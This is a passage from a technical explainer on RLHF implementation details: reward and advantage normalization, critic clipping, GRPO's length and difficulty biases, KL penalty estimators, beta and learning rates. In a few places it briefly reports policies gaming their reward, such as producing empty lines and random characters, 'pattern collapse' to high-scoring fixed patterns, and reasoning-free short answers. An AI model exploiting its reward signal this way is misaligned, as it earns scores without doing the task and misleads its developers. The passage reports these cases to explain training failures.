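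To compute the standard deviation, TensorFlow's function divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values $n$, while PyTorch's divides by $n-1$ by default. Dividing by $n-1$ changes the example's values from −0.58 and 1.73 to −0.5 and 1.5. The difference is negligible over thousands of tokens but not in a group of four.

### Which numbers go into the mean

PPO splits each batch into minibatches, and a program can normalize advantages over the whole batch or within each minibatch. Suppose the program splits the four example responses into two pairs, 0 and 0 in one and 0 and 10 in the other. Normalizing within each pair gives advantages of 0 and 0 in the first and −1 and 1 in the second. The two failures in the first pair are not penalized, while the failure in the second is penalized as strongly as the success is reinforced, only because of how the program shuffled the data. The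 same response can get a different advantage on the next pass, when the data is shuffled again. A similar problem arises when a minibatch is spread over several GPUs, because each GPU normalizes using only its own share of the data unless the code pools the statistics.

OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code normalizes advantages within each minibatch. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced a later OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. They used a batch of 512 responses and one minibatch, so normalizing per minibatch was the same as normalizing over the whole batch. Normalization seems to matter little in robot control, where Andrychowicz and colleagues switched the per-minibatch version on and off and saw no large effect on performance. Researchers who later retuned PPO for RLHF did measure a gain from normalizing advantages.

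Andrychowicz and colleagues found a larger effect from using outdated advantages. OpenAI's PPO program computes the advantages once per batch and then trains on them for several passes, while the critic used to compute them keeps changing. Recomputing the advantages at the start of each pass performed best of the four schemes they compared. OpenAI's program has to compute the advantages beforehand because it shuffles individual steps into minibatches, a detail the PPO paper does not mention.

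Language model responses differ in length, and programs fill the shorter ones with padding tokens. Padding has no real advantage, but code may store a zero there. Suppose four real tokens have advantages of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the program also counts four padding positions with an advantage of 0, the mean falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and the real tokens get −0.17, 0.51, 1.18 and 1.86. The second token's value has changed sign, so the update makes that token more likely instead of less likely. Even when the real advantages average zero, the extra zeros shrink the standard deviation and make the normalized values larger in magnitude. The correct version computes the mean and standard deviation over real tokens only, using a mask that marks the padding. The normalization function in OpenAI's 2019 code takes no mask and didn't need one, because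 that program always sampled responses of a fixed length. Copying the function into a program with variable lengths introduces the error.

### Reward scaling in PPO programs

Reward scaling was one of the three details that Engstrom and colleagues found necessary for PPO's highest scores in robot control. The program does not divide each reward by the spread of the rewards. It keeps a rolling discounted sum of past rewards and divides by the spread of that sum:

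$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \frac{r_t}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_t)}.$$

The rolling sum has roughly the same scale as the total that the critic has to predict. If a robot earns 1 at every step for 1,000 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the rolling sum climbs towards 100 and its standard deviation over the episode is about 20. Dividing by this standard deviation shrinks each reward to about 0.05, and the critic has to predict values of up to about 5 instead of 100. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards themselves would fail here, because identical rewards have a standard deviation of zero.

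The scheme does not subtract the mean because subtracting a constant from every step can change which behaviour earns the most when episodes vary in length, whereas dividing every reward by the same positive number never does. If a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, subtracting the mean reward of 1 would remove its incentive not to fall. The scheme's weakness is that its running estimate keeps changing, so the same reward is scaled differently early and late in training, and the critic has to adjust to changing targets.

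In Engstrom and colleagues' searches, the best form of reward scaling varied by task. For the version of PPO without a clip, the best settings scaled rewards by their spread on Walker2d and Hopper, and by the spread of their rolling sum on Humanoid.

Reward clipping comes after scaling, usually to the range [-10, 10]. The same search chose limits of 30 for Walker2d, 10 for Humanoid and 2.5 for Hopper. When typical scaled rewards are around 0.05, a limit of 10 affects only extreme events, such as a simulator failure. A tight limit hides differences between rewards, since a limit of 10 turns both 12 and 40 into 10. In RLHF, each response gets a single score, so clipping it would give a good answer and an excellent one the same reward if both scored above the limit. Clipping would also cap what the policy could gain by exploiting errors in the reward model.

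### Whitening with and without the mean

RLHF programs descended from OpenAI's 2019 code use another method, reward whitening. They whiten rewards with the same function they use for advantages, but turn on its option to add the mean back afterwards. In a Hugging Face example, nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0 range from −1.55 to 1.55 with the mean removed, and from 0.05 to 3.15 once it is added back.

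Restoring the mean does not make whitening a pure rescaling. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

so every reward also moves by a constant that depends on the minibatch. This can matter for the length of responses. Ignore the KL penalty and suppose that every response in a minibatch has 50 tokens, a score of 5 on the final token and a reward of 0 on the others. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7. After whitening with the mean restored, the final reward is 7.1 and each of the other tokens gets −0.04. A response ten tokens longer would lose a further 0.43. If the code removed the mean altogether, each extra token would cost 0.14, more than three times as much. The offset changes sign when the scores are negative, so early in training the same function could make longer responses more profitable.

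Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the main ablation of reward whitening in RLHF. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using four random seeds for each size, and GPT-3.5 compared the results with summaries written by people. With whitening, the models wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the models performed about equally well with and without whitening, so the drop seems to come from length rather than from lower quality at a given length. The per-token offset is one possible cause of the shorter output, but Huang and colleagues did not test it. They also found that GPT-3.5 generally preferred longer summaries more often, and could not say whether those summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was merely biased toward length.

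Normalizing rewards did improve stability in a small experiment reported in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), which used PPO to train GPT-SW3, a model with 1.3 billion weights. In the first attempts, the policy learned to exploit the reward model by producing empty lines and random characters, and the KL divergence rose sharply. Normalizing the reward model's output to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the start of training made the runs much more stable, but learning became slow and the final model was no better. The paper attributes the slowness to PPO's conservative updates. Another possibility is that smaller scores made the KL penalty relatively stronger, which would explain both the stability and the lack of progress.

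That side effect occurs because dividing the reward model's scores by $\sigma$ without changing $\beta$ is equivalent to keeping the original scores and using a penalty coefficient of $\beta\sigma$. Two groups that both report $\beta = 0.05$ can therefore be applying penalties of different strength. This can happen even within one study. Huang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ for every model size, but on their validation data the scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-weight reward model and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-weight one. Relative to the spread of the scores, the larger model's penalty was about 29% weaker.

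### Where the reward model puts zero

Preference data leave the zero point of the scores open, and OpenAI's two RLHF codebases set it differently. The 2019 code adjusted the reward model so that text sampled from the original pretrained model scored 0 on average, with a variance of 1. It did so by multiplying each score by a gain $g$ and adding a bias $b$:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma_D}, \qquad b = -g\,\mu_D,$$

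where $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the sampled text. If the scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, then $g = 0.25$ and $b = -0.5$, and a raw score of 6 becomes 1. The code applied this adjustment both before and after training the reward model.

For the later summarization work, OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Huang and colleagues did the same by averaging the scores of all the human reference summaries in the SFT data and building a correction into the reward model's final layer. A summary with a positive score therefore scores above the average human reference. The shift doesn't change the spread of the scores, so it affects $\beta$ less than the 2019 version does.

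Adding a constant to every final score does not change which response is best, and the critic can learn to predict the constant. In Huang and colleagues' program, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so it already has the same offset. The constant matters mainly when a program uses fixed numbers alongside the scores. For example, both OpenAI codebases appear to give a reward of −1 to a response that does not end properly. With the 2019 normalization, −1 is one standard deviation below the average sample, so the penalty is moderate.

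In the summarization setting, the same −1 penalty could act as a reward. Huang and colleagues print two summaries from their smallest SFT model that the largest reward model scored at −3.4 and −4.0. If such scores were typical, a policy could earn more by never finishing its summary. This did not happen in their runs, where the trained models learned to stop, but the same penalty code could cause the problem in a program whose rewards have a different zero point.

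### Clipping the critic's loss

The clipped critic loss in OpenAI's code, which the PPO paper leaves out, is

$$L^V = \max\left[(V - V^{\text{targ}})^2,\ \left(\text{clip}(V,\ V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\ V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V^{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $V$ is the new prediction and $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction from before the update. The idea is to keep the critic from changing too fast, by analogy with the clip on the policy.

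Suppose the old value is 1.0, the clip is 0.2, the target is 3.0, and training has moved the prediction $V$ to 2.0. The ordinary error is $(2.0 - 3.0)^2 = 1$. The clipped prediction is 1.2, so the clipped error is $(1.2 - 3.0)^2 = 3.24$. The loss takes the larger error. Since the clipped prediction stays at 1.2 whether $V$ is 1.9 or 2.1, the gradient is zero. The prediction is only halfway to the target, but this state contributes nothing more to the critic's training until the next batch. Without updates from other states, the critic would need roughly ten batches to get from 1.0 to 3.0, at about 0.2 per batch.

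The clip still allows corrections in the opposite direction. If the target were 1.1 and the prediction had overshot to 2.0, the ordinary error of 0.81 would exceed the clipped error of 0.01, and the gradient would pull the prediction back. The gradient is therefore unchanged for a prediction that overshoots like this, but it vanishes for one that is still approaching the target and has already moved by more than $\epsilon$.

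The effect of value clipping depends on the scale of the rewards, whereas a policy clipping limit of 0.2 means the same thing in every task because the probability ratio always starts at 1. OpenAI's PPO code still uses the same $\epsilon$ for both. For the robot that earns 1 per step, a limit of 0.2 is about 4% of the largest value with reward scaling and 0.2% without it. Removing reward scaling while keeping value clipping may therefore leave the critic almost unable to learn.

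Little experimental evidence supports value clipping. It did not help in Engstrom and colleagues' ablation and hurt performance in Andrychowicz and colleagues' survey, but both results come from robot control, where the critic starts with random weights and its predictions must change a lot. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model may need to change less, so clipping might do less harm in RLHF. Huang and colleagues set the clip range to 0.2, which is between a tenth and a seventh of the standard deviation of their reward models' scores. They ablated reward whitening but not value clipping.

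Andrychowicz and colleagues tested value normalization, another remedy for the scale problem, and got mixed results. The critic learns to predict targets after the running mean is subtracted and the result is divided by the running standard deviation, and the program converts the predictions back before using them. Normalization was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, but it significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. They suspect it changes how fast the critic learns. They turned off value clipping for this test because the two might interact, and they suggest this may explain why their Walker2d result differs from that of Engstrom and colleagues, who found that a form of normalization helped there.

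### Training without a critic

Dropping the critic removes the problems of value clipping and value scale altogether. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992, can treat a whole response as a single action and weight its gradient by the total reward minus a baseline. Its usual weakness is noise, so a modern version called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and uses the others as the baseline for each one. *Aligning to What?* (2025) sets out the gradient, which in the notation used above becomes

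$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline from the four-response example. Zeng and colleagues note that $R_i - b_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the advantage and that the method saves the memory a critic would need.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) removed PPO's components one by one and compared it with simpler methods on Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and model. RLOO beat PPO, DPO and RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best of several sampled responses. They argue that PPO is unnecessarily complicated when the policy starts as a pretrained language model.

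This seems to contradict Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments, where the plain policy gradient scored poorly. The plain policy gradient performs worse when a program makes several passes over each batch, because the data no longer match the current policy. Using each batch once avoids this problem. A pretrained model also produces sensible text from the start, whereas a simulated robot starts by moving at random. The size of the gap in *Back to Basics* still depends on how well its PPO baseline was tuned, a problem that also affects comparisons between PPO and TRPO.

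### Length normalization in GRPO

GRPO also replaces the critic with a comparison between responses, but it adds two divisions that RLOO lacks. One divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The other divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, $|y_i|$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\ell_{i,2}+\dots+\ell_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}, \qquad \ell_{i,t}=\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right).$$

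Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped objective for token $t$ of response $i$.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both divisions bias the training. For length, they argue that the correct gradient for a whole response is a sum over its tokens, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Dividing by length scales that gradient by a factor that depends on how long the response is.

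GRPO divides each response's advantage by its length in tokens. If two correct responses both have an advantage of 1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token response and 0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so the policy learns more from short correct answers. If two wrong responses of these lengths both have an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is ten times smaller for the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Over many updates, wrong answers can get longer as a result.

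DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without SFT, wrote steadily longer responses during reinforcement learning, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the growth may come from the division by length.

Their fix, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They report that it kept reasoning performance while stopping wrong answers from getting progressively longer, so the benefit is mainly that the model uses fewer tokens. Their best-known result, 43.3% (13 of 30 problems) on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also reflects their choice of prompt format and training set, so it does not isolate the effect of removing the divisions.

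The same division appears in PPO code, although the PPO objective for language models is a sum over tokens and doesn't include it, as GRPO's published formula does. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source PPO programs for language models, some of which predate GRPO, and found that all of them averaged the loss over the length of the response. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text segment has the same length and averaging is harmless.

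*RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes the length bias largely to wrong answers. It tested a simpler method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own sampled responses. As the argument about wrong answers predicts, training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training only on correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) examined whether the bias had distorted its own comparison between training on correct and on incorrect responses. Rerunning the experiments with the corrected version of GRPO did not change the performance trends. The bias therefore seems to affect length, but it need not overturn results about accuracy.

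DAPO, another GRPO variant, keeps the division but divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of the length of each response. Longer responses then count for more than they do in GRPO, as Lian (2025) points out in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*. Every token in a group gets the same divisor, which removes the bias between short and long answers to the same question. However, questions that produce long answers still get less weight per token than questions that produce short ones.

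### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Liu and colleagues call the effect of dividing by a group's standard deviation a difficulty bias. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation depends only on how many of the group's answers are correct. It is largest when half are correct and small when nearly all or nearly none are, so dividing by it gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions.

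Bay and Yearick worked out the exact size of the effect. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Before clipping and length normalization, GRPO's update is $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct answers and that of the wrong answers. Without dividing the advantages by $\sigma$, the update is $\sigma^2$ times that difference. The table shows both updates for a group of eight.

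| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Update size in GRPO | Update size without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Evenly split questions still produce the largest updates under GRPO, but dividing by the group's standard deviation narrows the gap between them and hard questions. A question with one correct answer in eight gets an update 66% as large as that of an evenly split question, compared with 44% without the division. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. This curve is steeper near 0 and 1, so raising a success rate slightly from 5% counts about 2.3 times as much as raising it by the same amount from 50%.

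Lian warns that when the rewards in a group are nearly identical, dividing by their tiny standard deviation can produce disproportionately large advantages. They are large only relative to the differences in reward, since no normalized advantage in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 for a group of eight. The problem is mild with right-or-wrong rewards, because a group of eight with both right and wrong answers always has a standard deviation of at least 0.33. It is more serious with a learned reward model, which can give equally good answers slightly different scores, and GRPO then magnifies these differences into full-sized updates.

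Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. With the division, very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7% of the gradient, up from 13.9% without it. They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each represented only by its probability of success. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them.

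That simulation suggests that the difficulty bias is not simply a defect, since a developer may want extra weight on hard questions. But the evidence is limited because neither the calculation nor the simulation involves training a language model. In a real model, learning one problem changes the answers to others. Some of the hardest problems may also have wrong answer keys, and giving those extra weight would do harm.

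Under both rules, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, because there is nothing to compare. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math this would happen to 44% of groups of eight. For a question the model gets right 5% of the time, the chance is 66%. Larger groups help, but the size needed depends on the question's difficulty. To get within 5% of the gradient that a very large group would give, a question the model gets right half the time needs 11 answers, and one it gets right 5% of the time needs 69.

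DAPO discards these groups and samples other questions in their place, a step called dynamic sampling. Lian trained models with PPO, GRPO and DAPO on an arithmetic puzzle called the Countdown Game, then tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. Larger groups made training more stable and improved accuracy, which fits Bay and Yearick's calculation. Dynamic sampling did not improve performance, and DAPO without it gave the best overall results. A possible reason, based on Bay and Yearick's formulas, is that discarding a group that contributes no gradient doesn't change the updates from the other groups, so the step helps only through the new questions it brings in.

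## KL penalties, learning rates and batch sizes

Rescaling rewards and advantages changes how strongly each response influences the policy update. How far the policy then moves depends on the KL penalty, the learning rate, the optimizer's constants and the amount of data used for each step. Papers usually report these settings, but the same value can have different effects in different implementations.

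### Two distances called KL

RLHF papers use KL divergence to measure both the change within one update, which PPO's clip is meant to restrict, and the total distance from the reference model, which the penalty restricts. Limiting the change per update does not limit the total distance, because small changes compound. If every update makes a token 1.2 times as likely, which a clip of 0.2 allows, the token is 6.2 times as likely after ten updates.

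*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL penalty the trust region of RLHF. This adds to the confusion, because TRPO's trust region surrounds the previous policy and moves with it at every update, whereas the RLHF penalty normally measures divergence from one frozen model.

### The penalty inside the reward

PPO programs for RLHF usually subtract the penalty token by token:

$$r_t = \text{score}_t - \beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

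Huang and colleagues' 2023 guide to OpenAI's code gives an example in which GPT-2 continues "usually" with ", he would". The reference model gives the three tokens log-probabilities of −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87. After a gradient step, the policy gives them −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23, so the differences are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. The score is 0.4 at the last token and zero at the others. Subtracting $\beta = 0.15$ times each difference from the score gives rewards of 0.05, 0.006 and 0.305. The first two tokens earn a small bonus because the policy is now less likely than the reference model to write them. The guide's own formula adds the penalty to the score instead of subtracting it, so a program that copied it literally would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

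When the KL penalty is part of the reward, whitening rescales it, the critic learns to predict it, and advantage estimation spreads it backwards over earlier tokens. An early token's advantage therefore includes penalties from later tokens, so training discourages a first word that leads to text the reference model would rarely write.

### The penalty inside the loss

GRPO subtracts $\beta\,\text{KL}_{i,t}$ from its clipped objective at each token instead of from the rewards, so the penalty is neither normalized nor clipped. Because GRPO normalizes its advantages, multiplying every reward by ten does not change the balance between reward and penalty. In a PPO program without reward whitening, it would make the penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. A $\beta$ of 0.04 in GRPO is therefore not comparable with a $\beta$ of 0.05 in PPO.

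The placement also affects groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. With the penalty in the loss, their advantages are zero, so only the penalty remains, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The loss version also penalizes each token only for its own distance from the reference model, given the text before it, and ignores how that token affects the distance at later tokens.

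Lian compared PPO with GRPO but put the KL penalty in the reward for PPO and in the loss for GRPO. The gap between the two methods therefore includes any effect of this difference in placement.

### Estimating KL from samples

The exact KL divergence for one token is a sum over the vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries for GPT-2, and computing it requires the full output of both models at every position. Most programs estimate it from the sampled token alone, using $d$, the policy's log-probability of that token minus the reference model's. The table shows three common estimates for a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.0201.

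| Estimate | If the policy samples A | If it samples B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 | 0.199 |
| $d^2/2$ | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0199 | 0.0041 |
| $e^{-d} - 1 + d$ | 0.0157 | 0.0269 | 0.0201 | 0.0055 |

The plain difference $d$ is correct on average, but single values are about ten times too large and can be negative. Half its square varies less but is slightly biased. Lian traces the last estimate to a 2020 note by John Schulman, PPO's lead author. It is correct on average, never negative, and here 36 times less variable than $d$. Its advantage in variability shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference model. For a sampled token with probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model, the last estimate is 493, while $d$ is −6.2.

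A KL estimate with lower variance can make a worse penalty. Suppose a program subtracts $\beta d$ from the reward. Sampling A then lowers the reward by $0.18\beta$ and sampling B raises it by $0.22\beta$, so the policy moves towards B, which brings it closer to the reference model's even split, as intended. If the program subtracts the last estimate instead, sampling either token lowers the reward, and sampling B lowers it more. Once a baseline has removed the average, the policy moves slightly towards A, away from the reference model.

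The situation reverses when the penalty is in the loss. The gradient of $d$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so a penalty of $\beta d$ does not pull the policy towards the reference model on average. The gradient of the last estimate does, but it matches the gradient of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which swaps the two models. The swap makes little difference when the policy is close to the reference model, but if the policy gave A a probability of 0.99, the gradient would be almost eleven times as large as that of the intended divergence.

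The usual choices, $d$ in the reward for PPO and the last estimate in the loss for GRPO, are therefore sound. Moving the penalty between the reward and the loss without changing the estimate can remove or reverse its effect.

### Fixed and adaptive beta

With a fixed $\beta$, the penalty per unit of KL divergence stays constant, and how far the policy moves from the reference model depends on the rest of the training setup. Finding a good value takes trial and error. For its PPO baseline, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) chose $\beta$ by hand from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a 5,000-fold range.

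An adaptive $\beta$ works the other way round. The developer chooses a target distance and the program adjusts the price to reach it. OpenAI's 2019 code uses

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left[1 + \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of responses in the batch, $\beta$ starts at 0.15 and the target is 6. With 512 responses per batch, $\beta$ can change by at most 1% at a time, and doubling it takes 68 batches. The inner clip gives a KL divergence of 60 the same correction as one of 7.2, so a sudden jump outruns the controller. The penalty version of PPO in the 2017 paper reacts much faster, doubling or halving its coefficient after a single update.

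Huang and colleagues describe this controller as tracking the distance between the current policy and the previous one, but it must be tracking the distance from the reference model. They found that the first two epochs of training in OpenAI's code changed the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.0004 per token, or 0.009 over a 24-token response, which is far below the controller's target of 6.

The adaptive scheme compensates for differences in reward scale. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, $\beta$ should settle about twice as high for the same KL target. A paper that uses this scheme has to report the target, since readers can infer little about the rest of the run from the starting value of $\beta$. The same target is much tighter for longer responses. A target of six is 0.25 per token over 24 tokens but 0.025 over 240.

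### A reference model that moves

The reference model does not have to stay frozen. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, updated it with an exponential moving average, a technique they credit to earlier OpenAI work. After each update, the program mixes a little of the policy's weights into the reference model's:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

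with $\eta$ slightly below 1. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the reference model follows at a distance of $\eta/(1-\eta)$ updates, which is 99 updates for $\eta = 0.99$. The penalty then limits the policy's speed more than its total distance from the SFT model. At $\eta = 1$ the reference model is frozen, and at $\eta = 0$ it is the policy from the previous update, so the moving average covers the ground between the two kinds of KL.

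Xu and colleagues reason that a frozen reference model keeps the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. Updating the reference model during training raised their scores beyond what their other improvements had achieved. However, the KL penalty then no longer limits how far the policy can end up from the SFT model. The reward model learned from text like the SFT model's, so its scores may become less reliable as the reference model moves.

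### What Zheng and colleagues monitored

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) published the first detailed study of how to keep PPO stable on a language model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA on 28,000 prompts that tested helpfulness and harmlessness. With a plain PPO implementation, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers better. The policy had found fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores, a failure they call pattern collapse.

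Since reward and loss did not reveal the problem, Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad runs and chose three other signals. These were KL divergence from the SFT model, average response length, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the policy's own text is to it. Collapsed models wrote uniformly longer answers with lower perplexity. The signals showed serious failures early but could not separate two models of similar quality. Reward model accuracy was also a poor guide to how well PPO would do. A reward model trained for 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full epoch, yet PPO did badly with it.

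Zheng and colleagues then tried remedies one by one. Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of their rolling sum, which Engstrom and colleagues had found necessary in robot control, made no visible difference. Normalizing the rewards and clipping them at ±0.3 standard deviations helped for a while, but the warning signals kept climbing. If the rewards are normally distributed, this clipping gives about three quarters of answers one of two values. Every remedy made training converge, but only adding a term for the policy's entropy or its KL divergence kept it stable for long. They concluded that constraining the policy was the key to PPO, and built their recommended version, PPO-max, around such constraints.

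### Experiments with beta

Xu and colleagues tested four values of $\beta$ on two tasks. For the first, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, and scored the results with a separate reward model not used in training. For the second, they trained Code Llama 13B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests.

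| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | none | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| APPS, PPO | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| APPS, DPO | none | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

There is no DPO result at zero because the DPO loss is then $\log 2$ whatever the policy does, so the model learns nothing.

On HH-RLHF, PPO's score barely changes between $\beta = 0$ and $0.1$ but drops 12% at $0.2$, and its lead over DPO falls from 0.107 to 0.032. A comparison that used $0.2$ for both methods would have found them nearly equal. DPO's score stays close to 0.6 throughout, but $\beta$ has a different role in its loss, so this does not show that DPO is less sensitive to the strength of the constraint.

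On APPS the drop at $\beta = 0.2$ almost disappears, perhaps because of the reward scale. A correct program earned a reward of 10, so a KL term of 5 cost it only 1 point, a tenth of its reward. If the reward model's scores on HH-RLHF varied by one or two points, as Huang and colleagues' scores did on summaries, the same penalty would cancel the difference between a good answer and an average one.

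PPO's score of 0.705 without any penalty may still be consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that training needed a constraint to stay stable. Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score, so a later collapse would not lower the reported score. They also normalized advantages and used batches of 512 responses, four times as many as Zheng and colleagues. Their scores at $\beta = 0.1$ match those of their full recipe, which suggests that the sweep used a moving reference model. A large $\beta$ could be more harmful with a frozen reference model than the table shows.

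Lian (2025) varied the KL coefficient $\beta$ in GRPO while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. Accuracy was best at 0.0075 and 0.01. Smaller values did not help, and 0.04 made the model significantly worse. DeepSeek had used 0.04 to train its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, so copying the published value would have given Lian a weak baseline. Among other differences between the two settings, DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and Lian sampled at most 8.

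Low values caused a different problem. As Lian reduced $\beta$, the policy wrote shorter answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned the reward. Lian blames GRPO's division by length, a code-level detail whose effects the KL penalty had been hiding, and found that a larger reward for proper formatting counteracted the shortening.

### Why some reasoning recipes drop the penalty

DAPO removes the KL penalty to let the policy explore more. The argument for this is stronger for reasoning than for chat, because a checker that tests whether an answer is correct stays reliable when the policy moves away from the SFT model, unlike a learned reward model. A model that has to learn long chains of reasoning may also need to move far from the SFT model. Removing the penalty also frees the memory that the reference model would use.

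Lian's results give the idea some support. DAPO without dynamic sampling scored 53.3% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, 50.3% for PPO and 48.4% for the untrained model. DAPO also changes the length normalization and raises the clip's upper limit, so these scores do not show how much of the gain came from removing the penalty.

Removing the KL penalty is risky when the group of responses sampled per question is small. With only two responses per question and no penalty, DAPO performed poorly, its gradients were much larger, and the policy moved far from where it started. Two responses give a very noisy advantage, and the penalty would have limited how far that noise could move the policy. Lian suggests that a larger $\beta$ can make up for a small group, so a recipe without the penalty may depend more on group size than one with it.

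### Learning rates and their schedules

Published learning rates for the policy vary widely. For models of about 7 billion weights, Zheng and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and about three times that for the critic. Xu and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for the policy, twenty times as high, and half that for the critic. In Lian's PPO experiments, a higher rate reached better accuracy sooner than $10^{-6}$ but with larger swings. Which rate looks better depends on when the run stops and on whether the researcher keeps the best checkpoint or the last one.

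OpenAI's PPO code anneals the learning rate, lowering it linearly to zero over the run from $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ on Atari games and $3 \times 10^{-4}$ on robot tasks. Its 2019 RLHF code does the same for the reward model and the policy. Large steps help early in training because the policy still has to change a lot. Later, the gradient is mostly noise, and smaller steps let the weights settle. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that annealing helped on four of five robot tasks, though the gains were small, according to the ICLR Blog Track guide.

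With annealing, the learning rate at any step depends on the planned length of the run. At step 500, it is at half its starting value in a 1,000-step run but has reached zero in a 500-step run. Stopping a long run early therefore gives a different model from completing a short one. Some programs also start with a warmup, which raises the rate from near zero. Zheng and colleagues used one for the first 10% of steps, when the critic is least accurate and Adam has seen few gradients.

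### Adam's epsilon

Adam, the optimizer in most of these programs, moves each weight by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon},$$

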